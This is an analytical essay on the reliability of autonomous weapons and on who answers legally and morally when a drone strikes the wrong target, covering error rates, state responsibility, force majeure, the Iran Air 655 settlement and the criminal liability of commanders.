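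Hardware reliability also depends on the environment. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* points out that the same rifle may jam more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. Soldiers know that sand gets into rifles, but they may not know that a lorry affects the drone's performance, so they would not know to repeat the test. More trials in the district where the drone will operate would help, as would a record of its mistakes there. A software update weakens all these results, because they come from an earlier version.

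### Twenty targets among 10,000 objects

Even an error rate that is accurate in the field can be misleading. Suppose a drone searches an area with 10,000 objects, of which 20 are real targets. It recognises all 20 but also mistakes 1 per cent of the other 9,980 for targets, which adds about 100 false alarms. Of the roughly 120 objects it would attack, about five out of six would not be real targets.

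The manufacturer could truthfully call this drone 99 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 9,900 of the 10,000 objects correctly. The people who live there care more about the share of strikes that hit the wrong thing, which is 83 per cent. The Patriot crews in Iraq faced the same problem, because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles.

The drone's error rate would have to be 0.01 per cent to bring the false alarms down to about one. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below that would take 29,956 trials without a mistake. A commander could greatly reduce false alarms more easily by using the drone where there are fewer other objects. If the same 20 targets stood in a military depot with 480 other objects, the same software would raise about five false alarms, and roughly one strike in five would be wrong. That may still be far too many. An error rate therefore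 means little to anyone who does not know how many civilian objects the drone will examine.

### Can an error rate be morally acceptable?

Several philosophers have asked whether it could be right to use a weapon that will sometimes choose the wrong person. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that using a highly autonomous weapon would be wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for its unjust killings. In his view, the designer and the commander cannot control what it decides, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that people who deploy nearly autonomous machines are responsible for what the machines do, just as people who give weapons to child soldiers are responsible for what the children do.

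They think the real gap is about blame, and they use a bridge to explain it. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability it ought to have, given the cost, the benefits and who would suffer if it failed. If it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton truck over it when it was marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible. But if everyone did their job and a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, nobody is to blame. The money needed to make it strong enough for that flood would have done more good elsewhere.

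Simpson and Müller apply this to weapons. Public authorities would set the tolerance level, engineers would build to it, and commanders would keep within the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties could be blamed for the deaths that followed. But if the level allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, and everyone had done their duty, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. Somebody might still owe compensation, as a drug company may for a rare side effect of a worthwhile medicine. (They call such killings malfunctions, which is a loose use of the word, since the weapon may have worked exactly as built.)

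One objection to accepting any error is that the civilians at risk never agreed to it. An army that sends machines in place of soldiers protects its own people but exposes the other side's civilians to the machines' errors. Simpson and Müller answer that this risk should be compared with the risk in a war fought by human soldiers, who also kill civilians. Similarly, villagers below a new dam face a new danger, but they are better off if the dam is less likely to drown them than the floods it prevents.

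They therefore set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both, most easily in air combat, under water or in nearly uninhabited areas. They do not claim that meeting the conditions is enough to justify a weapon, and they acknowledge that such a weapon might make going to war too easy.

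The number of attacks matters even once a war has begun. If human crews wrongly kill civilians in two attacks out of 100 and drones do so in one, drones halve the risk per attack. But if drones are so cheap that the army makes three times as many attacks, they cause three such incidents for every two the crews caused. The first condition covers this only if authorities measure civilians' total risk, not the risk per attack.

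Another difficulty is that learned errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. Simpson and Müller discuss a policy that lowers the total number of expected deaths from 40 to 11 by making 19 million people much safer and another million less safe. They agree that this is objectionable, since precautions have to be justifiable to each person at risk. Suppose that, of ten villages of equal size, a drone halves the risk in nine but triples it in the tenth, where lorries collect water. The average risk falls by a quarter, yet the people of the tenth village have good reason to object. On Simpson and Müller's principle, testers would have to show that the drone was safer in each kind of place, which takes far more trials than showing that it is safer on average.

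Another objection is that letting a machine choose whom to kill disrespects the person killed, however low its error rate. Simpson and Müller think that as robots become familiar, people will stop seeing this as disrespectful, much as they got used to artillery. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, concedes that what counts as respect depends largely on convention, but still thinks the objection is enough to justify a ban. Testing the weapon could not settle this disagreement, because it is partly about how attitudes will change.

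### Who signs for the remaining risk

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), published on the Blog of the APA, argues that autonomous weapons cannot commit war crimes and "can only malfunction or make mistakes". Quoting the ethicist George Lucas, it places responsibility on the whole system of people and machines. That system includes many people, but in the American armed forces at least one of them has to sign off.

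The procedure comes from MIL-STD-882E, a military standard on system safety. AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, gives its date as 27 September 2023. Engineers identify each hazard, reduce it where they can and rate the remaining risk by how severe and how likely an accident would be. A hazard that could kill someone ranks as high unless an accident is very unlikely. Under purchasing rules from 2013, a programme manager may accept low and medium risks, a more senior programme executive accepts serious ones, and the service's acquisition chief accepts high ones. The responsible official must accept the risk before people are exposed to the hazard. For serious and high risks, a representative of the weapon's future users must also formally agree, according to AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document*.

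The likelihood of failure is hard to estimate for learned software. The standard acknowledges this difficulty for software in general, so it rates software mainly by how much control it has and how bad the result could be. Software that selects and attacks targets by itself would rank near the top on both. Engineers can use this rating to decide how thoroughly to test the software, but the official who signs off on the drone can't use it to predict how many water tanks the drone will hit.

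The users' representative speaks for the soldiers who will operate the drone, but the procedure gives no one a similar role for the civilians who live where it will fly. If accident reports show that a hazard is worse than engineers thought, an official has to accept the revised risk, even if the original risk was already accepted. After the first wrong strike on a water tank, an army that followed the standard and kept the drone in service would have a document naming the person who agreed to continue. That document could matter if a court later asks who knew about the error.

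## When does the state answer?

A state may owe reparation for a strike even if nobody can name an official at fault. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Albader (2023) notes in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* that many of them reflect customary law. Under Articles 1 and 2, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations, though it may have a defence.

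Suppose an army sends the fuel-tank drone against a military depot. The drone instead hits a water tank 600 metres away and kills four people filling containers there. In one version, a hinge on a control flap snaps in flight because of a flaw deep in the metal that no reasonable inspection would have found, and the drone falls on the tank. In the other, every part works, but the software misidentifies the water tank as a fuel tank because a lorry is beside it. Operators had reported this error three times in the past month, and the army had neither retrained the software nor kept the drone away from water tanks.

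### Whose conduct was it?

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including the armed forces, is attributed to the state. Under Article 7, this holds even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so the conduct of an operator who launched the drone outside its approved area would still be attributed to the state. Because the army launched the drone in both versions, the attack is the state's act whatever went wrong afterwards.

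Article 91 of Additional Protocol I reinforces this rule in wartime. It makes a party to a conflict "responsible for all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces", in almost the same words as a Hague convention of 1907. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, reports that some commentators extend this to what soldiers do as private individuals, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting for the state. But the duty to compensate falls on a party that violates the Geneva Conventions or the protocol, so somebody still has to establish a violation when a state's forces cause a death.

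The commission's rules concern what human beings do or fail to do. Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that attribution therefore needs a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. An operator who has seconds to stop an air-defence system in automatic mode hardly influences what it hits, so Boutin looks instead to the commanders and politicians who decided to deploy the system and set its limits. She does the same for software that recommends targets faster than an operator can assess them. She thinks the link to any person could be too weak only for future systems that might evolve beyond human control. A state might then answer for the system as an agent under its direction or control, but she is uneasy about this because it treats a machine as something like a person.

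Gaeta replies that the commission never required such a causal link. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the attribution rules, described attribution as a legal operation that has nothing to do with natural causality. For attribution, the people who deployed the weapon need only have been performing a function of the state. Gaeta also finds Boutin inconsistent for treating the decision to deploy an almost fully autonomous weapon as close enough to the breach, but not the decision to deploy a fully autonomous one.

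Gaeta has the better argument for any weapon that soldiers launch. In practice the two scholars nearly agree, since Boutin also concludes that states face no responsibility gap. Gaeta worries that a government could exploit the doubt by arguing that a strike came from software nobody could explain or predict, and so was not its act.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, Pacholska (2022) traces the state's responsibility through the commander who authorised the weapon, but thinks this could become unfair to the commander if the weapon can change its own rules of operation beyond limits that people have set. Such a weapon might attack civilians even though it passed its legal review and the commander used it in the conditions for which engineers tested it. She suggests that the state should answer for the weapon directly, much as it answers for its organs,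 so that nobody has to find the commander's conduct wrongful. She presents this as a proposal for future law about weapons that did not exist when she wrote, and she does not mean that the weapon would have rights or moral standing.

Her proposal would spare the commander, but a court would still have to decide what the state had done wrong. A weapon cannot take or neglect precautions in the legal sense. The unfairness may also be smaller than she fears, because a state can owe reparation without anyone being punished.

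A violation is harder to attribute to a state when the state's own forces did not launch the weapon. Zigane's *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* discusses armed groups that receive weapons or planning help from a government. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, meaning that the state directed or enforced the violations themselves. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only overall control, such as a role in organising or planning the group's operations. Zigane prefers the tribunal's test for weapons with artificial intelligence because proving that a government had directed a particular violation would be extremely difficult.

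A state that helps another state can also be responsible under Article 16 if it knows the circumstances that make the other's conduct wrongful. If the army had given its drones to an ally without mentioning the three reports, the army would have known about the error even if the ally did not.

### Which duty did the state break?

The articles contain no general requirement of fault. A state can commit a wrongful act without intending harm, and sometimes without causing any damage. But the commission did not make states liable for everything that goes wrong. Whether knowledge or carelessness matters depends on the particular obligation.

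A claim over a stray weapon is therefore harder than the rules on attribution suggest. The duty to take feasible precautions is itself a standard of care, so an attacker who kills civilians breaches it only by failing to take a practicable precaution. The families of the four people at the water tank could prove that the army's drone killed their relatives without proving a breach.

In the case of the broken hinge, a claim against the state might well fail. The army had verified that the depot was a military objective, serviced the drone and chosen a sensible route. It could not have found the flaw, and unless hinges of this type had broken before, it had no reason to expect the failure.

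It is much easier to call the recognition error a breach. After three reports, the army could have retrained the software, kept the drone away from water tanks or attacked the depot with another weapon. In the Corfu Channel case, the ICJ held Albania responsible because it knew, or must have known, of mines in its waters and had not warned other states. The obligation was different, but the reasoning is similar, in that a government that knows of a danger and does nothing can be responsible for the omission.

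Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” In War*, argue that the law holds states as well as individuals responsible for preventing certain mistakes. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin ask whether errors are really mistakes if they recur in predictable ways and nobody studies or addresses them. For the drone, the answer depends partly on who had read the reports and what they could have done in a month. An army that had received the first report an hour before the launch would have a better case.

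It would not help the army if an official had accepted the recognition error as a tolerable risk under national purchasing rules. Under Article 3, a state cannot avoid responsibility by showing that its own law allowed the conduct.

A state may also have breached its obligations long before the launch. Boutin argues that states must build their legal obligations into military software while designing, training and testing it. She relies partly on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to respect and ensure respect for their rules. She also relies on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, under which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. If tests show that a system cannot comply, developers should stop or give people a larger role in its use. A state that buys software from a company must ask how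 it works and test it, and cannot use commercial secrecy or technical complexity as an excuse.

On this view, a state could be responsible for a negligently tested drone that had not yet hurt anyone. These earlier duties could even change the result for the broken hinge. If the army skipped a standard X-ray test when it accepted the drones from the factory, it could have discovered the flaw.

But most of the earlier duties are also duties of diligence. A state that tests its drones carefully and misses a rare flaw has probably complied with them. Under Boutin's approach, investigators can look for carelessness in more decisions, but they still have to find it. Proposed strict liability rules would remove that requirement.

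Harm to civilians can be strong evidence that an attack violated the ban on indiscriminate attacks, but a violation also depends on what the attackers aimed at, what they knew and what else they could have done. Some writers move too quickly from harm to breach. Zigane, for example, treats the harm that Israel's use of artificial intelligence has done to civilians in Gaza as a violation of the ban. Gaeta points out that armed forces keep secret much of the information needed to establish a violation, so it matters who has to prove what.

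### Is an honest mistake a violation?

The duty of distinction forbids attacks on civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether a state violates it when its soldiers make a mistake of fact, such as taking civilians for fighters. If the ban is strict, the state has violated it however careful its army was. If the ban allows for honest and reasonable mistakes, the question is again what the soldiers should have known.

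Pacholska tests this with an invented case. Villagers pursued by fighters flee towards a military base at night, carrying machetes to defend themselves. The base's automated defences identify the villagers as a possible threat. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming. Human sentries then report that the group looks hostile, and the commander authorises fire. If no other precaution was feasible, Pacholska thinks one can defend the view that the state has not violated the duty of distinction. It makes no difference to her whether the false information came from software or from the sentries. But if a fully autonomous system had fired without anyone confirming the target, she would find a violation, because the commander had not done everything feasible to verify it.

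Pacholska acknowledges that her evidence is modest. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which ruled on violations in the war between those countries, considered Eritrean shelling that had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible for this damage, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians "or other unlawful conduct". In 2017 the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians. Pacholska adds that Israel, New Zealand and the United States officially read intent into the rule, and that no state has clearly taken the opposite position.

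The Eritrean ruling supports her less than it first seems to, because the commission also named indiscriminate attacks as unlawful and so did not decide that a state is responsible only if it meant to hit civilians. The High Court was reviewing arms exports to Saudi Arabia, and its remark may not have been necessary to its decision. Three governments that fight wars or prepare for them also have an interest in a rule that excuses mistakes, though states' views help to form customary law.

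Gaeta takes the stricter view. She rejects the argument that the targeting rules implicitly permit honest and reasonable mistakes, at least for the ban on attacking civilians. In discussing it, she cites Marko Milanović, who wrote about mistakes of fact on the blog *EJIL: Talk!* in January 2020. The wording of Additional Protocol I gives her view some support. The basic ban does not mention a state of mind, but the provision on grave breaches, the most serious violations, covers wilful attacks. This suggests that the drafters mentioned intent where they wanted to require it. The reply is that nobody can direct an attack at civilians without some idea of whom they are attacking.

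Even the more forgiving view requires the mistake to be reasonable. It draws on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general whom an American tribunal acquitted after the Second World War over the devastation of northern Norway. Under this rule, courts judge commanders by what they knew at the time, not by hindsight. The Lieber Institute's *Honest Errors, the Rendulic Rule, and Modern Combat Decision-Making* reports that a group of historians, lawyers and ethicists re-examined the case and found the acquittal questionable, but concluded that the rule now covers only errors that are both honest and objectively reasonable.

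The army with three reports in its files could not meet that test. Its operators may have sincerely believed that the drone would find the depot, but the army had good reason to doubt it. The state is therefore responsible on either view. Pacholska cites the 2015 American air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as an unintended attack that lawyers commonly treat as a violation. The strike followed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

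The disagreement would matter more if the drone had never before mistaken a water tank for a fuel tank and careful testing had not revealed the problem. On Gaeta's view, the state would probably have violated the ban, because its weapon singled out a civilian object and attacked it. If reasonable mistakes are an excuse, the state might not have violated it. In the case of the broken hinge, it is doubtful even on Gaeta's view whether the state violated the ban, since neither a soldier nor the software aimed the drone at the water tank.

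How a state classifies an error could affect the outcome. According to Pacholska, lawyers have traditionally not considered harm from a technical error to be a violation. She asks whether false information from an AI intelligence system is a technical error or a mistake of fact, and warns against classifying every malfunction of such systems as technical. If a government could classify the water tank error that way, it would not have to show that the mistake was reasonable. A policy note by HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, raises a similar concern about the term "unintended engagements", which may not match established legal standards. A strike that the operators did not intend may still be unlawful.

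### Can the state plead force majeure?

The articles contain six defences, and Gaeta thinks force majeure is the only one that might apply to an unintended engagement. Under Article 23, the state has to show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it materially impossible, not just difficult, to perform its obligation. The defence is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or together with other causes, or if the state had assumed the risk.

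The defence fails at the first step for the known recognition error, because the army's own operators had warned of it. The army could also have complied by leaving the drone on the ground. An older accident shows how neglect defeats the defence. In 1906 a French warship was holding rifle practice off the Chinese harbour of Chefoo when a bullet killed an American naval officer on a passing ship. The United States accepted that the death was an accident, but argued that the French officers should have stopped firing when the ship came into the line of fire. France paid reparation.

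The broken hinge is a better candidate for force majeure. According to a United Nations study cited by Albader, force majeure may apply when a military aircraft in distress accidentally releases its bombs, provided the crew could not have avoided the emergency. Similarly, nobody could have steered the drone away from the people at the water tank once the hinge had snapped.

Some lawyers reject the defence of force majeure for any violation of the law of war, because Article 91 makes states responsible for "all acts" of their forces. Albader does not go that far, and points out that an arbitral tribunal accepted the defence when enemy action destroyed a French company's lighthouse, which Greece had requisitioned during the First World War. But she argues that it must always fail for autonomous weapons, because earlier accidents, such as the one with the anti-aircraft gun at Lohatlha, have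 put states on notice that such weapons malfunction. In her view, a state that chooses to launch one anyway has assumed the risk. She applies the same reasoning to a weapon that hackers take over.

The view that a state assumes the risk of failure by using an autonomous weapon probably goes further than the present law. The commission explained that a state's acceptance of a risk must be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Launching a drone at a depot is not a promise to the people at a nearby water tank. Albader compares autonomous weapons with satellites, because a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. But states accepted that liability in a treaty, and they have no such treaty for autonomous weapons. If using a weapon meant assuming every risk that it might fail, states also could not plead force majeure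 for bombs that fell from a damaged aircraft.

Her argument is stronger when the state created the danger. If it sent an untested drone over a town, the crash would be due to its own conduct, even if a gust of wind also contributed. But the commission left the defence open to a state that acted in good faith and unwittingly contributed to an unforeseeable event. An official who signs to accept a known error rate might not be making a promise to the victims, but the state would then find it very hard to call the next error unforeseen.

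Albader also relies on Article 26, under which none of the defences can excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which international law permits no departure. She counts the basic principles of the law of war among these norms. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ called many rules of this law "intransgressible" but did not decide whether they were peremptory.

Force majeure would seldom affect a claim about precautions. If the army took every feasible precaution, it has not breached that duty and needs no defence. If it was careless, its neglect rules the defence out. Force majeure could matter if Gaeta is right that an honest mistake still violates the ban on attacking civilians, because a careful state might then need an excuse. But Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet the conditions.

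### What did the United States admit over flight 655?

States often settle such claims before any court rules. On 17 May 1989 Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over the airliner the Vincennes had shot down. According to the ICJ's overview of the case, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran relied on two aviation treaties, the 1944 Chicago Convention and the 1971 Montreal Convention, and also complained that the United States had refused to compensate it. The United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The judges were due to hear those objections in September 1994, but that August the two governments announced they were negotiating, and the hearing never took place.

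Iran and the United States settled in February 1996. The *Settlement Agreement*, published by the International Court of Justice, records that the United States recognised the incident as a "terrible human tragedy" and expressed "deep regret". It contains no admission that the United States had broken the law, and the parties agreed that it would not be a legal precedent. On 22 February the International Court of Justice (1996) removed the case from its list. It had not ruled on its jurisdiction or on whether a crew's misreading of correct data made their state responsible.

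The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, but only $61.8 million was for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. That sum did not cover the other 42 people who died. The rest settled other disputes, and the Iran-US Claims Tribunal (1996), which hears claims between the two countries, recorded that the total included the balance of an existing account. Briscoe, in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, reported the State Department's assurance that no American money would go to the Iranian government.

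The settlement resembles an ex gratia payment, which is money paid to victims without admitting legal responsibility, although the agreement does not use that term. Unlike a simple gift, it required Iran to give up its claims and protect the United States against any further claim Iran might bring over the incident. Once both sides had signed, the United States had a legal duty under the agreement to pay, though it had not admitted any breach.

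Ex gratia payments are poor evidence of what the law requires. Some scholars have argued from such payments to victims of honest mistakes that states do not regard those mistakes as violations. Pacholska finds this argument feeble, because states make the same kind of payment after obvious violations. The payment alone does not show whether a government paid out of sympathy, to improve relations or, as the maker of the Danish Harpoon may have done, to avoid a long trial.

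A state found responsible can also owe more than money. Boutin notes that it must stop the wrongful conduct and offer appropriate assurances that it will not happen again. Other states may be able to demand this too. Zigane argues that states owe compliance with the fundamental rules of the law of war to the whole international community, so any state can object to a breach and take lawful measures in response, such as suspending arms exports. She adds that alliances and the arms trade make governments reluctant to do so.

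If a hidden flaw in a hinge caused the deaths, an ex gratia payment might be the most the victims' families could obtain. If the known recognition error caused them, a finding of responsibility would also oblige the army to correct the software or stop using the drone where it might attack another water tank. An ex gratia payment alone would leave the army free to keep using the drone unchanged.

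## When can a commander or operator be punished?

A state can owe reparation for a strike even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that not every violation of the law of war is a war crime. To punish a commander or operator, a court or military superior must find that person at fault, and there are three main routes. Prosecutors can charge either one with committing a war crime directly. They can also charge a commander under the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Finally, the armed force can treat the conduct as a service offence, such as dereliction of duty, which does not require a war crime.

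In the earlier example, an army sent its drone to attack a depot, but the drone killed four people at a water tank with a lorry beside it. Operators had reported the same error three times in the previous month. Whether anyone goes to prison depends mostly on who had read those reports and what they expected to happen.

### Intent, recklessness and carelessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person must act with intent and knowledge to be punished, unless another provision sets a different standard. For a consequence such as a death, the person must have meant to cause it or been aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's appeal judges have interpreted those words to mean virtual certainty. Recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unjustified risk of a result without wanting it, is not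 enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) cites the court's 2012 judgment against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, on this point.

Additional Protocol I has a wider standard. It makes an attack on civilians a grave breach if it is committed "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. In 2003, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) read "wilfully" to include recklessness but not mere negligence when they convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. For war crimes in general, Cox (2021), in *Recklessness Intent and War Crimes*, finds that international tribunals have accepted recklessness only in specific, limited conditions.

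The difference could decide the case of the operator who launched the drone at the depot:

| What the operator knew | Guilty under Article 30? | "Wilful", as the ICTY read it? | Dereliction of duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the lorry beside the water tank and knew the drone would attack it | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Had read the three reports but did not check for lorries | Probably not | Possibly | Probably |
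| Had a duty to read the reports but did not | No | No | Probably |
| Could not have known of the error | No | No | No |

The "possibly" in the second row depends on more than the size of the risk, because recklessness requires the risk to be unjustified. Launching without a check is easier to justify if the depot is about to supply an attack on a town than if the army could have waited until the next morning.

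An honest mistake of fact may protect an individual better than it protects a state. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required intent or knowledge. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An operator who carelessly but sincerely believed that the tank held fuel did not intend to attack a civilian object. Targeting software can make such a belief easier to form and to prove, since the operator can point to a screen that labelled the object a fuel tank. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on autonomous weapons, Gaeta and Bo mention automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too much, as one reason for concern about such software.

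The army's most obvious failing in this example was taking no precautions after three reports. But Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that international law does not make a failure to take precautions a crime in itself. They add that the war crime of indiscriminate attack has no agreed international definition. The state may therefore have clearly broken its obligations even though nobody in its army has committed an international crime.

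Sometimes the high standard of intent is easy to meet, and then a malfunction is no defence. The ICC's crime of directing an attack at civilian objects does not require the weapon to hit them. If the people who programmed the drone in Zaporizhzhia knew that the petrol station was an ordinary civilian one and meant the drone to attack it, they could be guilty even though the drone hit a wall first.

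An operator may also do wrong after the launch. Marta Bo has considered whether a person who fails to interrupt an unlawful attack could be guilty of committing it by omission. Gaeta and Bo say her argument applies only if people can supervise the weapon and stop it. If a drone has no link to its operators, prosecutors have to rely on the decision to launch it.

### One strike or a thousand?

Knowledge is harder to judge when all anyone has is an error rate. Suppose that the drone attacks the wrong object in 1 per cent of its engagements, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one wrong strike in *n* engagements is 1 − 0.99^*n*:

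| Engagements | Expected wrong strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 300 | 3 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 99.996% |

If each engagement has an independent 1% chance of a wrong strike, an operator who launches one drone can truthfully say that a wrong strike was unlikely. A commander who approves a thousand engagements has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of avoiding one. The commander therefore knew that a wrong strike would occur in the ordinary course of events if Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies to the whole campaign, whereas nobody had that knowledge if it applies to each launch separately.

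Criminal courts normally judge a particular attack, with a place, a date and victims, and prosecutors have to prove what the accused knew about it. The crime of attacking civilians also requires someone to direct the attack at them, and expecting a few of a thousand drones to hit civilians by mistake is not obviously the same as directing one at them. Any general who orders a long bombing campaign knows that some bombs will kill civilians by mistake. If that knowledge were enough for intent, nearly every wartime commander would be a war criminal. Just Security's *What Mental State is Required to Commit a War Crime?* explains that civilian deaths do not by themselves make a strike unlawful, even if the attackers expected many of them.

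The total number of expected wrong strikes still matters for proportionality. The Rome Statute separately criminalizes launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the overall military advantage. A commander who sends a swarm of 300 drones in a single attack has to expect about three wrong strikes, which makes it harder to defend the attack by citing the low risk of each launch.

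An average can also hide what a person knew. The drone's error depends on the lorry, so the risk in any one launch is higher or lower than the 1 per cent average. An operator who has read the reports and can see a lorry beside the tank knows that the drone will probably attack. If there are no lorries in the district, the risk may be close to zero.

Buchan and Tsagourias accept that a commander might be directly guilty if the weapon operates in a well-defined environment against stable targets planned in advance. But if a weapon that can choose targets as it goes enters a complex and changing environment, they think one cannot say that the commander intended a war crime or knew that one would occur. This view is too generous to a commander who knows exactly which mistake the weapon makes and sends it where it will make that mistake.

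### Can a weapon be a subordinate?

Because they see this limit on direct guilt, Buchan and Tsagourias turn to command responsibility. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under their effective control. The commander must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those responsible, even though he or she knew, or should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit them. This clearly applies when human operators use drones to commit war crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias, who write about autonomous cyber weapons, would extend commanders' responsibility to the actions of the weapons themselves.

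They argue that soldiers make their own decisions but are still subordinates, because they act within a system of orders, training, supervision and correction. An autonomous weapon also operates within a system of command, although the commander controls it by technical means. Some of that control is general, such as setting the framework in which all the weapons operate, and some applies to one weapon in particular circumstances. General control is important for weapons that nobody can reach after launch. One example they give is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. It could not communicate with its operators because the facility's network had no connection to the internet, so people had to build any control over its behaviour into it beforehand.

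Alessandra Spadaro, writing in the same journal issue as Bo, disagrees with him and argues that a weapon is not a subordinate. Current law favours her view, because command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a crime normally requires a state of mind, which a drone does not have. Some of the commander's duties can apply to drones, since a commander can prevent further strikes by grounding them or having engineers retrain them, but the duty to punish cannot, because there is nobody to hand over to a prosecutor.

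The extension would also have an odd result. If the drone's attack on the water tank counted as a subordinate's crime, a commander who merely should have known about the software error could be guilty of a war crime, while an operator who had read all three reports and launched the drone anyway would probably be innocent under Article 30.

### After the third report

The operators of a weapon are subordinates even if the weapon is not, and warnings about earlier failures can count against their commander. Under Additional Protocol I, superiors are responsible if they had information that should have enabled them to conclude that a subordinate was going to commit a breach. In 2001 the ICTY's appeal judges said this information need not be specific. It could be enough for a commander to know that some soldiers were violent or unstable, or had been drinking before a mission. But the judges also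 held that failing to look for information was not itself an offence. The Rome Statute's phrase "should have known" seems to set a stricter standard, which matters if a commander never asks to see error reports.

Reports about a drone differ from reports about drunken soldiers because they alert a commander to errors rather than crimes. They help to prove command responsibility only if they also suggest that operators are committing crimes, for example by knowingly sending the drone where it will attack a water tank. They are more useful as evidence of the commander's own state of mind. A commander who has seen one report might reasonably wait a day for engineers to check it. But a commander who has seen three and orders another launch near water tanks without any new precaution is knowingly taking the risk, and could be reckless even if the same software error was an honest accident at first.

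The defence would ask whether the reports reached the commander, whether they came from similar places and whether they concerned the same version of the software. If engineers had retrained the drone after the second report and assured the commander that they had fixed the problem, the commander would have a good answer. That answer would be weaker if the commander knew that nobody had tested the new version.

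### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers worry that autonomous weapons will create a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves punishment. Sparrow opposes such weapons because of this gap, on the premise that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for wrongful deaths. The programmers might be held responsible, but they may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and the more freedom they give it, the less they control its choices. The commander gave the order but did not determine which target the weapon chose. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

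One reply to Sparrow is to reject his premise. If a hidden flaw in a hinge makes a drone crash, nobody may be to blame for the deaths, but hardly anyone concludes that armies must stop using machines with hinges. Simpson and Müller's example of a bridge also supports this reply, because it falls in a flood that its builders were right not to plan for. Sparrow could answer that a hinge, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not select anyone to kill. That difference matters, but it is a reason to object to machines selecting whom to kill, whether or not anyone can be punished.

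Simpson and Müller offer another reply, comparing people who deploy autonomous weapons with people who arm child soldiers. The moral argument is convincing, at least if the people who deployed the weapon knew how unpredictable it was. In criminal law, though, such conduct is recklessness, which Article 30 excludes. Part of the gap is therefore real at the ICC, but autonomy did not create it, since a human crew that recklessly fires on the wrong building can also escape conviction. States could narrow the gap by making recklessness enough for more war crimes.

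Some scholars have proposed making the weapons themselves criminally liable, an idea Thomas Weigend examines in the issue Gaeta and Bo edited. Sparrow's point about punishment is a strong objection to this proposal. Gaeta and Bo prefer to close any gaps with existing or new theories of human responsibility, and to focus on regulating how states develop and use the weapons.

If careful engineers tested the drone in the district where it would be used and the error had never appeared before, nobody may deserve punishment for the first wrong strike. Convicting someone anyway would ensure that somebody answered for the strike, but it would punish a person who had done nothing wrong.

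### Dereliction of duty and the Kunduz hospital

Armed forces can punish carelessness that war crimes courts cannot. Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for American service members, covers disobeying orders and dereliction of duty, including through neglect. Prosecutors do not have to show that anyone meant to harm civilians. Without a trial, superiors can also impose administrative measures such as a reprimand or removal from command.

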